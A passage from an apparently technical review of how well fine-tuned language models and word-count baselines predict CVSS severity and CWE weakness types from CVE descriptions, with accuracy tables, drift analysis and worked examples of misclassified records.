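Dixit and colleagues trained their models on records with CVE IDs from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 36,325 records with 2024 IDs. Each record needed an English description of at least 20 characters, a CVSS version 3 vector and a specific weakness type. Of the 2024 records that the CVE programme had not rejected, about 94% met these requirements. Phi-3.5's pretraining data reportedly end in October 2023, so the model could not have learned the 2024 labels in pretraining either.

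The split uses the year in the CVE identifier, not the publication date, so some records numbered 2023 were probably published in 2024, after the first test records. This leak should be much smaller than with a random split, and any effect would be to make the results look slightly too good.

An individual developer, harinpurumandla, ran a similar test in *cve-severity-net* with a fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a Google language model with 250 million parameters. The model predicts the eight metrics, and the test records are from 2025.

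| | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5 | Word-count baseline, formula scoring | cve-severity-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | About 40,000 (2022–23) | About 40,000 (2022–23) | About 200,000 (2016–23) |
| Test records | 36,325 (2024) | 36,325 (2024) | 40,179 (2025) |
| Tier accuracy | 69.9% | 67.1% | 67.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.557 | 0.516 | Not reported |
| Exact vectors | 48.8% | 44.1% | 44.9% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

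Always answering "Medium" would have been right for about 48.6% of the 2024 records. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 beats that by 21 points, but it beats the word-count baseline by only 2.8 points (95% interval 2.4 to 3.1). With so many test records, chance is an unlikely explanation for the smaller lead. However, the interval reflects only the choice of test records. Dixit and colleagues trained each model once, and a second training run could give a slightly different result. Fine-tuning makes a far larger difference, since the same Phi-3.5 without it reached 20.8% on a sample of 2,000 records.

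The FLAN-T5 model had five times as much training data as Phi-3.5 but did only about as well as the word-count baseline. The two language models were tested on different years, so these results can't rank them. But tier accuracy in the two independent tests was within three points, so just under 70% is a reasonable expectation for this type of model. Neither test covers 2026, when the number of records more than doubled.

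### What the drop on later records shows

During training, Dixit and colleagues repeatedly checked Phi-3.5 on 1,000 held-back records from 2022 and 2023. The final version did much better on these than on the 2024 records:

| | 2022–23 sample | 2024 records |
|---|---|---|
| Tier accuracy | 76.3% | 69.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.586 | 0.557 |
| Exact vectors | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.63 | 0.85 |

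The 6.4-point drop in accuracy is too large to be explained by chance alone, since the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is about 2.6 points. The change in the mix of severity tiers doesn't explain it either. The 2024 records include more Medium flaws and fewer Critical ones than the training years, but if the mix had stayed the same and the model had kept its 2024 recall for each tier, its accuracy would still be about 70%.

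Several other causes remain. The random sample comes from the same two years as the training data, so it has the near-duplicate problem on a smaller scale. Dixit and colleagues also used it to choose which saved version of the model to keep, which makes the result look slightly better than it is. The 2024 records contain new products and new phrasing, and NIST's analysts may have changed how they score.

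*Automated Software Vulnerability Assessment with Concept Drift* (Le, Sabir and Babar, 2021) suggests that the passage of time greatly affects severity predictions. The experiment used 105,124 NVD records and the three severity tiers of CVSS version 2. An average of 7,345 new terms appeared in the descriptions each year, with 14,684 in 2017. "Android", for example, first appeared in 2008.

They compared random validation with year-by-year validation, which trains on earlier years and tests on the next. Averaged over seven labels, random validation overstated the later F1 scores by about 0.02 more than year-by-year validation did. For the severity tier, the two methods gave similar results. In the year-by-year validation, the best severity classifier scored 81.4%, but none of the final models exceeded 68.6% on records from 2016 onwards. Because this validation already kept the years apart,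 most of the drop must have come from changes in the records or their labels, or from the choice of final model.

The 6.4 points in the newer study therefore roughly estimate how much accuracy falls on later records for all these reasons together, not just leakage. A direct check for leakage would be to remove every held-back record with a close match in the training data and score the rest, but Dixit and colleagues did not do this. The 13-point gap between VLAI and the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 is even harder to interpret because the two models also differ in their sources, labels and amount of training data.

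### One wrong metric is often enough

The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 gets 87.9% of the individual metric values right, and it gets all eight values right in 48.8% of records. If its mistakes were independent, that second figure would be at most 36% (0.879 to the eighth power). It is higher because the mistakes cluster in difficult records.

| Wrong metrics | Share of 2024 records | Tier still correct |
|---|---|---|
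| None | 48.8% | 100% |
| One | 25.5% | 51% |
| Two | 12.7% | 39% |
| Three or more | 13.0% | 25% |

A single wrong metric changes the severity tier about half the time. Two wrong metrics can cancel out, for instance when the model overestimates impact but underestimates how easy the attack is.

Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!*, found a similar gap using GitHub bug reports as input. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the metrics, training it on older reports and testing it on the newest tenth of 6,446. Its F1 score, weighted by class frequency, averaged 0.874 over the eight metrics but was only 0.672 for the severity tier calculated from them.

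Whether a mistake matters depends on the metric and on where the score lies. Take a flaw in a website that needs no privileges and one click from a victim, with a low impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. If Scope is Unchanged, the score is 5.4. For Changed scope, *CoSA* (2026) gives the following version of the formula:

- Impact = 7.52 × (combined impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined impact − 0.02)^15
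- Score = 1.08 × (impact + exploitability), capped at 10 and rounded up

The combined impact is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.392, which gives an impact score of 2.73. With an exploitability of 2.84, the overall score is 1.08 × 5.56 = 6.01, rounded up to 6.1. A wrong Scope value changes this score by 0.7 points but leaves the flaw in the Medium tier.

Privileges Required often has a larger effect. For CVE-2024-0003, this metric alone accounted for the difference between the NVD's score of 7.2 and the model's 9.8. Even the middle value, Low, would have given a score of 8.8, just below Critical.

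Privileges Required is also the metric models get wrong most often. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 predicts it correctly for 78.8% of records, the word-count baseline for 76.5% and the FLAN-T5 model for 75.8%. Among the Phi-3.5 vectors with exactly one mistake, 38% have it in Privileges Required, followed by Availability (17%) and User Interaction (12%). Correcting Privileges Required alone would raise the share of fully correct vectors from 48.8% to about 58.5%.

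High accuracy on a metric can be misleading. All the trained systems score above 90% on Attack Complexity, but 94.3% of the test records have the value Low, so a program that always answers "Low" would do about as well. The fine-tuned model predicts High for 1.8% of records, while NIST chose it for 5.7%.

### Too many Criticals and almost no Lows

On average, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 scores the 2024 records 0.33 points too high. It labels 7,568 of them Critical, compared with 4,800 in the NVD. It finds 76.9% of the flaws the NVD rates Critical, but only 48.7% of its Critical labels are correct. It predicts a score of exactly 9.8 for 20.0% of records, while the NVD gives that score to 10.5%.

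The individual metrics show where the extra points come from:

| Metric value | NVD | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges Required: None | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| Privileges Required: High | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Confidentiality: High | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Integrity: High | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Availability: High | 48.8% | 55.3% |
| Availability: Low | 9.0% | 0.2% |

All six differences raise the scores. But the model also predicts Required for User Interaction a little too often and Changed for Scope a little too rarely, which lowers scores slightly.

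This pattern can arise even if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that, of ten records with similar descriptions, six need no privileges and four need low ones. A model that has learned these proportions gives None a probability of 60% for each record. Because it always outputs the most probable value, it predicts None for all ten and gets four wrong, all in the same direction.

Models that predict the tier or score directly don't have the same tendency. The word-count baseline labels slightly too few records Critical when it predicts the tier directly. Another word-count program, which uses ridge regression to predict the score as a single number, is only 0.08 points too high on average. But it rarely predicts very high or very low scores, so its mean error on Critical flaws is 1.23 points, compared with 0.53 for the fine-tuned model.

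VLAI also predicts the tier directly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy write that its mistakes on recent records were usually one tier off and often slightly too high. CIRCL's *vulnerability-severity-classification-roberta-base*, the documentation page for a more recent version, gives results for each tier on CIRCL's own evaluation set, with an overall accuracy of 81.8%. They show no excess of Critical labels. Dixit and colleagues publish recall and F1 for each tier, from which the precision of their model follows:

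| Tier | VLAI recall | VLAI precision | Phi-3.5 recall | Phi-3.5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 65% | 11% | 70% |
| Medium | 87% | 84% | 75% | 83% |
| High | 81% | 82% | 64% | 66% |
| Critical | 74% | 76% | 77% | 49% |

The two models can't be ranked because their test sets are too different. VLAI's recall and precision for Critical vulnerabilities are nearly equal, while Phi-3.5's are 28 points apart. A team that switches from one model to the other can expect both the number of urgent alerts and the accuracy to change.

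Low is the weakest tier for both. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 correctly labels only 11.4% of the Low flaws, and its scores for them are off by 2.9 points on average, which is often a large enough error to put a Low flaw in the High tier. It labels roughly 110 of the 36,325 records Low, usually correctly.

The main reason is probably a lack of examples, as Low flaws make up less than 2% of the training data. With formula scoring, giving rare values more weight in training raised the word-count baseline's recall for Low from 6.2% to 19.2%, but fewer than a third of the resulting Low labels were correct. Dixit and colleagues did not try an equivalent method on Phi-3.5.

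Macro-F1 is unstable because so few records are rated Low. On the 1,000 held-out records, Phi-3.5's macro-F1 fell from 0.621 to 0.586 over the last 1,000 training steps, while its accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Only about 17 of those records are rated Low, so different predictions on a few of them could account for much of the fall.

### Scoring the weakness type instead of the flaw

In one of its worst mistakes on Low-severity flaws, the model overestimated the severity of CVE-2024-0257, a heap-based buffer overflow in RoboDK, a program for simulating industrial robots. A crafted project file causes the overflow, and according to the description the resulting memory corruption "may crash the application". The NVD's score is 3.3 (Low), but the model predicted 7.8 (High).

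The two vectors agree on how hard the attack is and differ only in the three impact metrics:

- NVD: impact 1.41 + exploitability 1.83 = 3.24, rounded up to **3.3, Low**
- Model: impact 5.87 + exploitability 1.83 = 7.70, rounded up to **7.8, High**

Heap overflows often let an attacker run their own code, which justifies a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the model predicted all three. NIST counted only a limited loss of availability, evidently because it took the last sentence of the description at face value. All four trained systems made the same mistake on confidentiality and integrity, so the language model made no better use of the word "crash" than a system based on word counts.

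CVE-2024-10214, a flaw in the messaging software Mattermost, is a harder case to score. When someone logs in to the desktop app through single sign-on, the software creates two sessions, one of them with incorrect settings. The NVD scores the flaw 3.5 (Low), but the model predicted 9.8 (Critical) and got five of the eight metrics wrong. It also chose improper authentication as the weakness type. Dixit and colleagues think the model treated a session-handling error as a way to bypass the login.

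The description doesn't mention any harm, and it contains no reassuring detail that the model could have missed. A human analyst might hesitate or look for the vendor's advisory, but the model filled in the values that usually go with login flaws.

The model can use mitigating details when they are explicit. The description of CVE-2024-0149, a flaw in an NVIDIA graphics driver, mentions unauthorised access to files but describes the likely result as "limited information disclosure". The model predicted the NVD's vector exactly, with a score of 3.3.

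### Short descriptions

Mistakes are more common when there is little text. Dixit and colleagues divided the 2024 records into four equal groups by the length of the description:

| Length of description | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5 | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter (up to about 194 characters) | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| Second quarter (to 285) | 69.7% | 67.2% |
| Third quarter (to 444) | 74.4% | 71.0% |
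| Longest quarter | 73.9% | 70.6% |

The fine-tuned model predicts the exact vector for 42.0% of texts in the shortest quarter and 55.5% in the longest. Accuracy rises by almost 13 points from the shortest quarter to the third quarter, then levels off. The model's lead over the word-count model is smallest on the shortest texts, which give it little context.

Many of the shortest descriptions consist of a product name and a weakness type. Microsoft describes both CVE-2024-0056 and CVE-2024-0057 as a "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability", the first in two database components and the second in .NET and Visual Studio. NIST set Attack Complexity to High for the first and Low for the second. Neither description explains the difference, and the fine-tuned model predicted Low for both.

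Le and colleagues found 64 records whose descriptions contained no words from their model's vocabulary, so the model would have made the same prediction for all of them. These descriptions averaged 8 words, compared with 39 in the whole data set. Many followed a fixed pattern, such as reporting a cross-site scripting flaw in a WordPress plugin, with only the plugin's name and version changing. Models that split rare words into pieces avoid the vocabulary problem, but the pieces of a plugin's name still contain little information about severity.

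Description length may not be the whole cause, because vendors that write short descriptions may also have products whose flaws are harder to score. But the results of Pan and colleagues suggest that missing information plays a part. Their system adds facts about the affected project and summaries of any code and screenshots in the bug report. Its F1 score for the severity tier was 0.672 with all of these, 0.646 without the project facts, and 0.634 without the code summaries.

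One example is a report that Nextcloud's desktop program changed folder permissions while synchronising files. From that text alone, the attack vector could be Local, Adjacent or Network. Given the added context that Nextcloud is a cloud storage service, Network is the obvious choice.

### What to expect from 1,000 new records

Suppose a security team runs the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 1,000 new records that resemble those from 2024. About 132 are Critical by the NVD's standards. The model flags 208 as Critical:

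- about 102 of the flags are right
- about 106 are false alarms
- about 30 Critical flaws get a lower label

Critical records make up 49% of the flagged records, compared with 13% of all records and about 4% of the 792 records without a flag.

Most of the 30 missed flaws probably still get a High label. The model's scores for Critical flaws are off by 0.53 points on average. Even if all of that error came from the missed flaws, their scores would be only about 2.3 points too low on average. A flaw that should score 9.8 would then get about 7.5, which is still in the High range. Checking the High labels as well would recover many of the missed flaws, but it would mean checking about 350 more of the 1,000 records.

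The word-count baseline shows how much the scoring method matters. Three versions of it have the same tier accuracy of 67.1%, but they would give the team very different lists:

| Program | Flagged as Critical | Right | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, tier predicted directly | 129 | 67 | 62 | 65 |
| Word counts, formula scoring | 213 | 97 | 116 | 35 |
| Word counts, formula scoring, more weight for rare values | 154 | 75 | 79 | 57 |
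| Fine-tuned Phi-3.5 | 208 | 102 | 106 | 30 |

Formula scoring adds 84 flags to the direct version's list, and the number of correct flags rises by 30. The team would look at almost three more records for each additional Critical flaw it finds. Dixit and colleagues recommend formula scoring for the baseline unless false alarms are the greater concern. The fine-tuned model produces slightly fewer flags than the baseline with formula scoring, and five more correct ones.

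The number of false alarms also depends on how common Critical flaws are. In Epoch AI's data, they made up 11% of the scored records from January to November 2026. Epoch AI uses the CNA's score first, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the NVD's 13%. If the share were 11% and the model made mistakes at the same rates, it would flag about 194 of every 1,000 records as Critical, and 44% of those flags would be right. At that rate, it would have flagged more than 3,300 of the 17,223 records from November 2026, including nearly 1,900 false alarms.

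## How accurate are weakness-type predictions, and which types get confused?

The fine-tuned Phi-3.5 matches the NVD's weakness type for 70.9% of the 2024 records and its severity tier for 69.9%, although the weakness type is much harder to guess. There are only four severity tiers, and always answering "Medium" would be right almost half the time. The same test records have 512 different weakness types. Always answering with the most common type, cross-site scripting (CWE-79), would have been right for only 21% of the 2023 records counted by Simonetto, Oostveen and colleagues (2026) in *Knowing your weaknesses is your greatest strength*.

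### A long tail of nested types

Most weakness types rarely appear in CVE records. *Multi-Class vs. Multi-Label BERT for CVE-to-CWE Mapping* (Kelm, Bockermann and Frochte, 2026) examined 249,867 records from 1999 to 2024. Of the 968 types in the CWE catalogue, 664 appeared at least once, but only 83 appeared in 100 or more records.

Common weakness types are often easy to predict because the description names them, as in "SQL injection" or "XSS". Talibzade and colleagues think such keywords explain why word-count classifiers do so well on CVE text. Rare types have fewer training examples, and their descriptions often lack a standard phrase that identifies them.

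Weakness types are also nested, unlike severity levels. The catalogue has four levels, from broad "pillars" through classes and bases to narrow "variants", and the right level depends on how much detail the description gives. Simonetto and colleagues give the example of CVE-2009-2824, which reports "multiple buffer overflows" in Apple's font software. The text doesn't specify whether the program reads or writes outside the buffer, so the broad CWE-119 is the best label. A model that always chose the narrowest type would have to guess.

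### Results on later records

In the test by Dixit and colleagues, the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 beats the word-count baseline by 3.7 points (95% interval 3.4 to 4.0). Both depend heavily on the 100 types that were commonest in the training data:

| 2024 records | Number | Fine-tuned Phi-3.5 | Word-count baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 commonest types | 33,302 | about 76.7% | about 73.3% |
| All other types | 3,023 | 7.0% | 0% |
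| All types | 36,325 | 70.9% | 67.2% |

The baseline scored zero on the 3,023 rarer cases because it learned only the 100 most common types and an "other" class, which always counts as wrong. Phi-3.5 can output any CWE number, but it got only about 212 of those cases right.

Phi-3.5's accuracy falls less on later records for weakness types than for severity. It got 74.2% of weakness types right on the held-back records from 2022 and 2023, 3.3 points more than on the 2024 records. The drop for severity was 6.4 points. With only 1,000 held-back records, the true drop for weakness types could be anywhere from close to zero to 6 points.

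Among the 100 most common weakness types, the word-count baseline also misclassifies about 86% of the records that Phi-3.5 misclassifies. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the descriptions or the labels.

Two examples from Dixit and colleagues support this. CVE-2024-0204 is an "authentication bypass" in the file-transfer product GoAnywhere MFT. The model predicted CWE-287 (improper authentication), but the NVD lists CWE-425, which covers pages an attacker can open directly by URL. The description of CVE-2024-0149, the NVIDIA driver flaw, mentions unauthorised access to files, and the model predicted CWE-200 (exposure of sensitive information). The NVD lists CWE-125, an out-of-bounds read, which the description doesn't mention. The model predicted the CVSS vector correctly for both records.

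The model may also default to CWE-287 for flaws that involve access. It chose CWE-287 for CVE-2024-0003, which the NVD labels as improper privilege management (CWE-269), and for the Mattermost session flaw. Dixit and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

### 87.4% on the clearer cases

*Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) reports much higher accuracy with a smaller model. Mosievskiy fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the encoder behind VLAI, to choose among 205 weakness types. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, labeled the 234,770 training descriptions.

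Mosievskiy froze the first eight of the encoder's 12 layers for four epochs, training only the other four and the classification head, and then trained the whole network for nine epochs. The first phase protects the pretrained layers, as in CVSS-BERT. The benefit was small, with validation accuracy rising from 87.7% to 88.0%.

The test set has 27,780 records:

| | RoBERTa-base | Word-count baseline |
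|---|---|---|
| First answer correct (top-1) | 87.4% | 84.9% |
| Correct type among the first three (top-3) | 94.7% | 92.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.607 | 0.452 |

The wide gap in macro-F1 means that the language model's main advantage is on rarer types. Even so, its results for them are uneven:

| F1 score of the type | Number of types | Test records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 64 | about 22,000 |
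| 0.3 to 0.8 | 104 | about 5,500 |
| Below 0.3 | 32 | about 278 |

The 32 weakest types have about nine test records each, so one or two mistakes can change their scores a lot.

The 87.4% is not comparable with the fine-tuned Phi-3.5's 70.9%. Mosievskiy kept only test records on which Sonnet and the NVD agree, which removes most of the ambiguous ones. He also doesn't describe splitting the data by date, so the model may have trained on records newer than those in the test. He warns that accuracy on ordinary NVD records will be lower.

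### Why the same model scores 75.6% on CTI-Bench

CTI-Bench, a public benchmark from 2024, includes CVE records with the NVD's weakness types. Mosievskiy's model predicts the correct type for 75.6% of the benchmark's 1,000 records from 2023 and 2024 (95% interval 72.8% to 78.2%), 11.8 points below its score on his own test set. On another 1,000 records from 2011 to 2021, it scores about 71.8%.

Mosievskiy gives three reasons for the gap:

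- **Filtering.** CTI-Bench keeps the ambiguous records that his own test set leaves out.
- **Level of detail.** The model often gives a narrow type where the NVD has the broader one above it. Counting parent and child types as equal turns 109 wrong answers into right ones and raises the score to 86.5%.
- **Label errors.** Some of the NVD's labels are simply wrong.

These reasons overlap, so their effects can't be added up. Mosievskiy notes that 86.5% is almost as high as 87.4%, but only the first figure counts parent-child confusions as correct. His filter had already removed the records on which Sonnet and the NVD chose different levels of detail. Much of the effect of filtering therefore comes from removing those differences.

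Across the whole database, Sonnet's label matches the NVD's exactly for 73.1% of records, and for 84.5% if parent and child types count as a match. The model, which learned from Sonnet, scores about two points higher on each measure, at 75.6% and 86.5%. A model that copied Sonnet perfectly would probably do no better, so the benchmark mainly measures how much Sonnet's labelling practices differ from the NVD's.

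The results for individual types fit this explanation. The model is more than 95% accurate on types with a distinctive vocabulary but only 24.2% accurate on CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write). It usually predicts one of that type's children instead, CWE-121 (stack-based overflow) or CWE-122 (heap-based overflow).

Mosievskiy removed the benchmark's records from the training data but kept other records from the same years, so this isn't a test on later records either.

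### Other models on CTI-Bench

Mosievskiy collected these scores for the 1,000 newer records:

| Model | Parameters | Year reported | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-Gemini v1 (Google) | Not public | 2025 | about 86% |
| SecLM (Google) | Not public | 2025 | about 85% |
| Mosievskiy's RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 2026 | 75.6% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning (Cisco) | 8 billion | 2026 | 75.3% |
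| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco) | 8 billion | 2025 | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 2024 | 72.0% |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-70B | 70 billion | 2025 | 71.1% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct (Cisco) | 8 billion | 2026 | 70.4% |
| Llama-Primus-Base (Trend Micro) | 8 billion | 2025 | 67.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not public | 2024 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Not public | 2024 | 66.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 70 billion | 2024 | 65.9% |
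| LLaMA3-8B | 8 billion | 2024 | 44.7% |

The 2024 scores are out of date because those models are several generations old. The table includes no general-purpose frontier model from 2026, so it provides little evidence of what the best models can do now.

The small RoBERTa model classified only three more records correctly out of 1,000 than Cisco's reasoning model, a difference well within the margin of error. The two perform about equally on this task, although Cisco's model is 64 times the size and can do many other tasks.

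Google's lead of about ten points is too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain because Mosievskiy read the two scores off published charts. He suspects Sec-Gemini looks up the CWE definitions before it answers. The benchmark's records and their NVD labels are also public, so a large model may have been pretrained on some of them.

### Different encoders, same mistakes

Kelm and colleagues investigated whether the mistakes come from the model or from the catalogue. They fine-tuned standard BERT and two encoders with extra pretraining on security texts, SecureBERT and CySecBERT. They did this for the 83, 47 and 25 most common types, with five random training runs each. They split the records at random, so the scores probably overstate performance on new records, but the comparison between encoders is still fair.

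| Macro-F1, one type per record | 83 types | 47 types | 25 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.672 | 0.725 | 0.809 |
| SecureBERT | 0.674 | 0.733 | 0.813 |
| CySecBERT | 0.677 | 0.736 | 0.812 |

The choice of encoder changes the score by at most about one point, while reducing the number of weakness types from 83 to 25 raises it by about 14 points.

Kelm and colleagues compared the encoders' mistakes by tabulating how often each encoder confused each weakness type with every other, leaving out correct predictions. The correlation between these tables was above 0.92 for every pair of encoders, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

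The five most frequent confusions among the 25 commonest types were:

| Reference label | Prediction | Share of the type's records |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-77, command injection | CWE-78, operating-system command injection | 28–30% |
| CWE-269, improper privilege management | CWE-284, improper access control | 16–17% |
| CWE-287, improper authentication | CWE-284, improper access control | 9–10% |
| CWE-78, operating-system command injection | CWE-77, command injection | 8–9% |
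| CWE-476, NULL pointer dereference | CWE-20, improper input validation | 8–9% |

In the first four rows, one type is a broader version of the other. The types in the last pair are less closely related, though a program that fails to check its input may well end up using a null pointer.

Kelm and colleagues conclude that clearer labelling guidelines, or training that takes the hierarchy into account, would help more than a better encoder. The correlation alone is limited evidence for this, because the three encoders have similar designs and learned from the same labels. But Phi-3.5 and the word-count baseline, which are very different systems, also fail on mostly the same records.

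The study also tested multi-label training, in which the model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each type and can therefore choose several for a flaw with more than one weakness. This did worse than single-label training in every comparison. CySecBERT's macro-F1 fell from 0.677 to 0.516 with 83 types and from 0.812 to 0.792 with 25.

One reason is that fewer than 1% of the records have several labels, so the model has few examples to learn from. It also assigns labels too readily. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% closed the gap for the 25 most common types. For routine labelling, predicting a single label is simpler and at least as accurate.

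### How much should a score forgive?

A strict score treats CWE-78 in place of CWE-77 as no better than a completely unrelated answer. The benchmark guide *hierarchical scoring system* argues that a prediction close to the correct type in the hierarchy is a smaller error. Kelm and colleagues put this into practice by sorting types into families by hand and accepting any answer from the right family:

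| Number of types | Errors within the family | Strict macro-F1 | Macro-F1 by family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 17% | 0.677 | 0.698 |
| 47 | 23% | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| 25 | 42% | 0.812 | 0.898 |

The rise from 81% to 90% applies only to the 25 most common types. In the set of 83, only 19% of the types share a family with another type, so counting confusions within a family as correct adds just two percentage points. The result also depends on how the types are grouped into families, and other groupings of the same 25 types gave between 84% and 91%.

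Some of these families are too broad to be useful to a developer. The injection family includes both SQL injection and cross-site scripting, so the relaxed score counts one as correct when the answer is the other. But fixing SQL injection usually requires a safer database query, while fixing cross-site scripting requires safe handling of text before it reaches a web page. Mosievskiy's rule allows only a direct parent or child, so it counts CWE-77 as correct for CWE-78 but doesn't count SQL injection as correct for cross-site scripting.

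### Choosing the family first

Simonetto and colleagues use the hierarchy to make the prediction. Their system covers 57 types, which account for 95% of the labelled records, and works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, turns the description into a list of numbers.
2. A small network uses those numbers to choose one of 28 broad types.
3. Another small network, trained only on that type and its children, makes the final choice. It can also keep the broad type if the description doesn't support a narrower one.

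Llama 2 with a two-stage choice of weakness type had an average F1 score of 0.736 over ten runs, weighted by how common each type is. The same model scored 0.715 without the two-stage choice.

The first step, choosing the family, limits the whole system's accuracy because the last network can't correct a wrong family. This first step had a weighted F1 of 0.838, but only 0.446 for CWE-20 (improper input validation). It misclassified 16% of CWE-20 records as injection flaws and about 9% each as information exposure and buffer errors. CWE-20 is hard to separate from these types because missing input checks can lead to all of them.

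The final choice is more accurate when the children are more distinct. The network almost always distinguishes CWE-415 (freeing memory twice) from CWE-416 (using memory after freeing it), with a combined F1 of 0.986. Within the injection family, the network finds 97% of the SQL injections and 91% of the operating-system command injections, but only 47% of the records labelled with the more general CWE-77.

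The new system's advantage over older methods may not hold on new records. On 2,777 records published after Llama 2's release, its macro-F1 fell from 0.648 to 0.538, and two older neural networks fell by similar amounts. One of those networks scored higher than the new system on weighted F1 (0.766 against 0.692). The newer records had an unusual mix of weakness types, with 15% NULL pointer dereferences compared with 1.7% before, so neither the fall in macro-F1 nor the older network's higher weighted F1 is a reliable forecast.

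CVE-LMTune, a tool from the University of Lorraine, also supports this approach. According to *Code for the Paper "Multi-Taxonomy Vulnerability Classification with Hierarchically Finetuned Language Models"* (2026), it can train either one flat model for all weakness types or several models for different levels of the hierarchy. It can do the same for two catalogues of attack methods, CAPEC and MITRE ATT&CK.

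Terranova, Rekbi and colleagues (2026) report micro-F1 scores for flat weakness-type models. Micro-F1 pools all predictions, so common types dominate the score. SecBERT, an encoder pretrained on security texts, reaches 0.784, compared with 0.771 for SecRoBERTa, another such encoder, and 0.766 for plain BERT. As in the study by Kelm and colleagues, the choice of encoder makes little difference.

### V2W-BERT's 97%

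*V2W-BERT* (Das, Serra and colleagues, 2021) reported an accuracy of 94% to 97%, which was the best-known result for this task for several years. The result is now dated but still appears in comparisons. The model takes a CVE description and the definition of a weakness type and estimates whether they match. It starts with 34 broad types and works down through their subtypes.

Das and colleagues report a strict score for the single best path through the hierarchy and a relaxed score that allows up to 20 paths. An answer counts as correct under the relaxed score if the right type is anywhere on those paths.

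| Test records | Single best path | Up to 20 paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 1999–2020 | 89.2% | 97.2% |
| 2018, after training on 1999–2017 | 83.6% | 94.4% |
| 2019–2020, after the same training | 73.5% | 91.5% |

Mosievskiy criticises the 94–97% results because a random split can put similar records in both the training and test sets. This criticism applies to the 97% but not to the 94%, which comes from a test on records later than those used for training.

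Relaxed scoring adds 11 points to V2W-BERT's score for 2018 and 18 points for 2019–2020, a larger effect than going from the random split to the 2018 records, which lowers the strict score by less than 6 points. The 73.5% is the closest to what a user would have experienced with a model one or two years out of date. It is also close to the fine-tuned Phi-3.5's 70.9%, although V2W-BERT had only 124 types to choose from.

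### Rare types

The number of types a study includes strongly affects its score. Simonetto and colleagues trained and tested their system with six different sets of types, of which four show the trend:

| Types included | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.683 |
| 57 | 0.588 |
| 91 | 0.546 |
| 124 | 0.321 |

The last step adds only 33 types, but they are so rare that the average falls by 0.225.

Giving rare types more weight in training doesn't solve the problem. Simonetto and colleagues tried this, as well as generating artificial examples, and performance fell by 2% to 5%. Kelm and colleagues gave rare types extra weight and used fewer examples of the most common types, which changed macro-F1 by only 0.2 points.

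V2W-BERT's use of the definitions is more promising because it lets the model choose a type that had no training examples. Its best single path was right for 28% of 89 records of such types from 2018, but for only 10% of 247 from 2019–2020. For types with 1 to 100 training examples, it was right for 48% of records from 2018 and 41% from 2019–2020.

A flaw of a rare type is therefore likely to get the label of a more common one. Mosievskiy's model chooses from 205 types, which don't include every type in the catalogue, so it always mislabels a flaw of any other type. A reader can't tell from the label alone that the correct type wasn't an option.

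### Heap overflow or out-of-bounds write?

The strict score can count a correct but less specific label as an error, as it does for the RoboDK flaw, CVE-2024-0257. According to its description, the overflow is on the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. RoboDK writes data past the end of a block of this memory, so the flaw is an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) and, more precisely, a heap-based overflow (CWE-122). The NVD lists CWE-122, but the fine-tuned Phi-3.5 predicted CWE-787.

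Mosievskiy's model makes the opposite mistake on CTI-Bench, where it predicts CWE-122 for records that the NVD labels CWE-787. Each model probably learned the level of detail common in its training labels.

The difference hardly matters to a developer repairing RoboDK, because both labels point to a write without a proper length check, and the repair is to add one. CWE-787 leaves out where the memory is, but the description here includes it. The location affects temporary protection, since compilers can add checks that detect overflows on the stack, but these don't protect the heap.

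If a description mentions only an out-of-bounds write, a model that answers CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow) is guessing that the overflow is on the heap. If it is actually on the stack, a developer may start by looking in the wrong part of the code. Parent-child scoring accepts CWE-122 for a record labelled CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) whether the overflow is on the heap or the stack, so some of the 109 answers it counted as correct on CTI-Bench may be wrong guesses.

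An analyst who only needs to send the record to a team that handles memory errors can use either CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) or CWE-122 (heap overflow). The difference matters more when analysts filter or count records by type. Simonetto and colleagues report that CWE-787 accounts for 11% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so an analyst might well filter for it. The filter would miss every heap overflow that a model labels CWE-122. If the team switched from NIST's labels to Mosievskiy's model, out-of-bounds writes would appear to become rarer.

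The analyst can avoid this by counting CWE-121 and CWE-122 as part of CWE-787. Grouping one level higher, under CWE-119, would also include out-of-bounds reads, which typically leak data, whereas out-of-bounds writes can let an attacker take over the program.

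## How reliable are the labels that the models learn from?

A severity accuracy of 70% means a model agrees with the NVD on 70% of records. How good that is depends on how often two experienced people would agree on a record's severity and how often the NVD's label is right.

### People disagree with each other and with themselves

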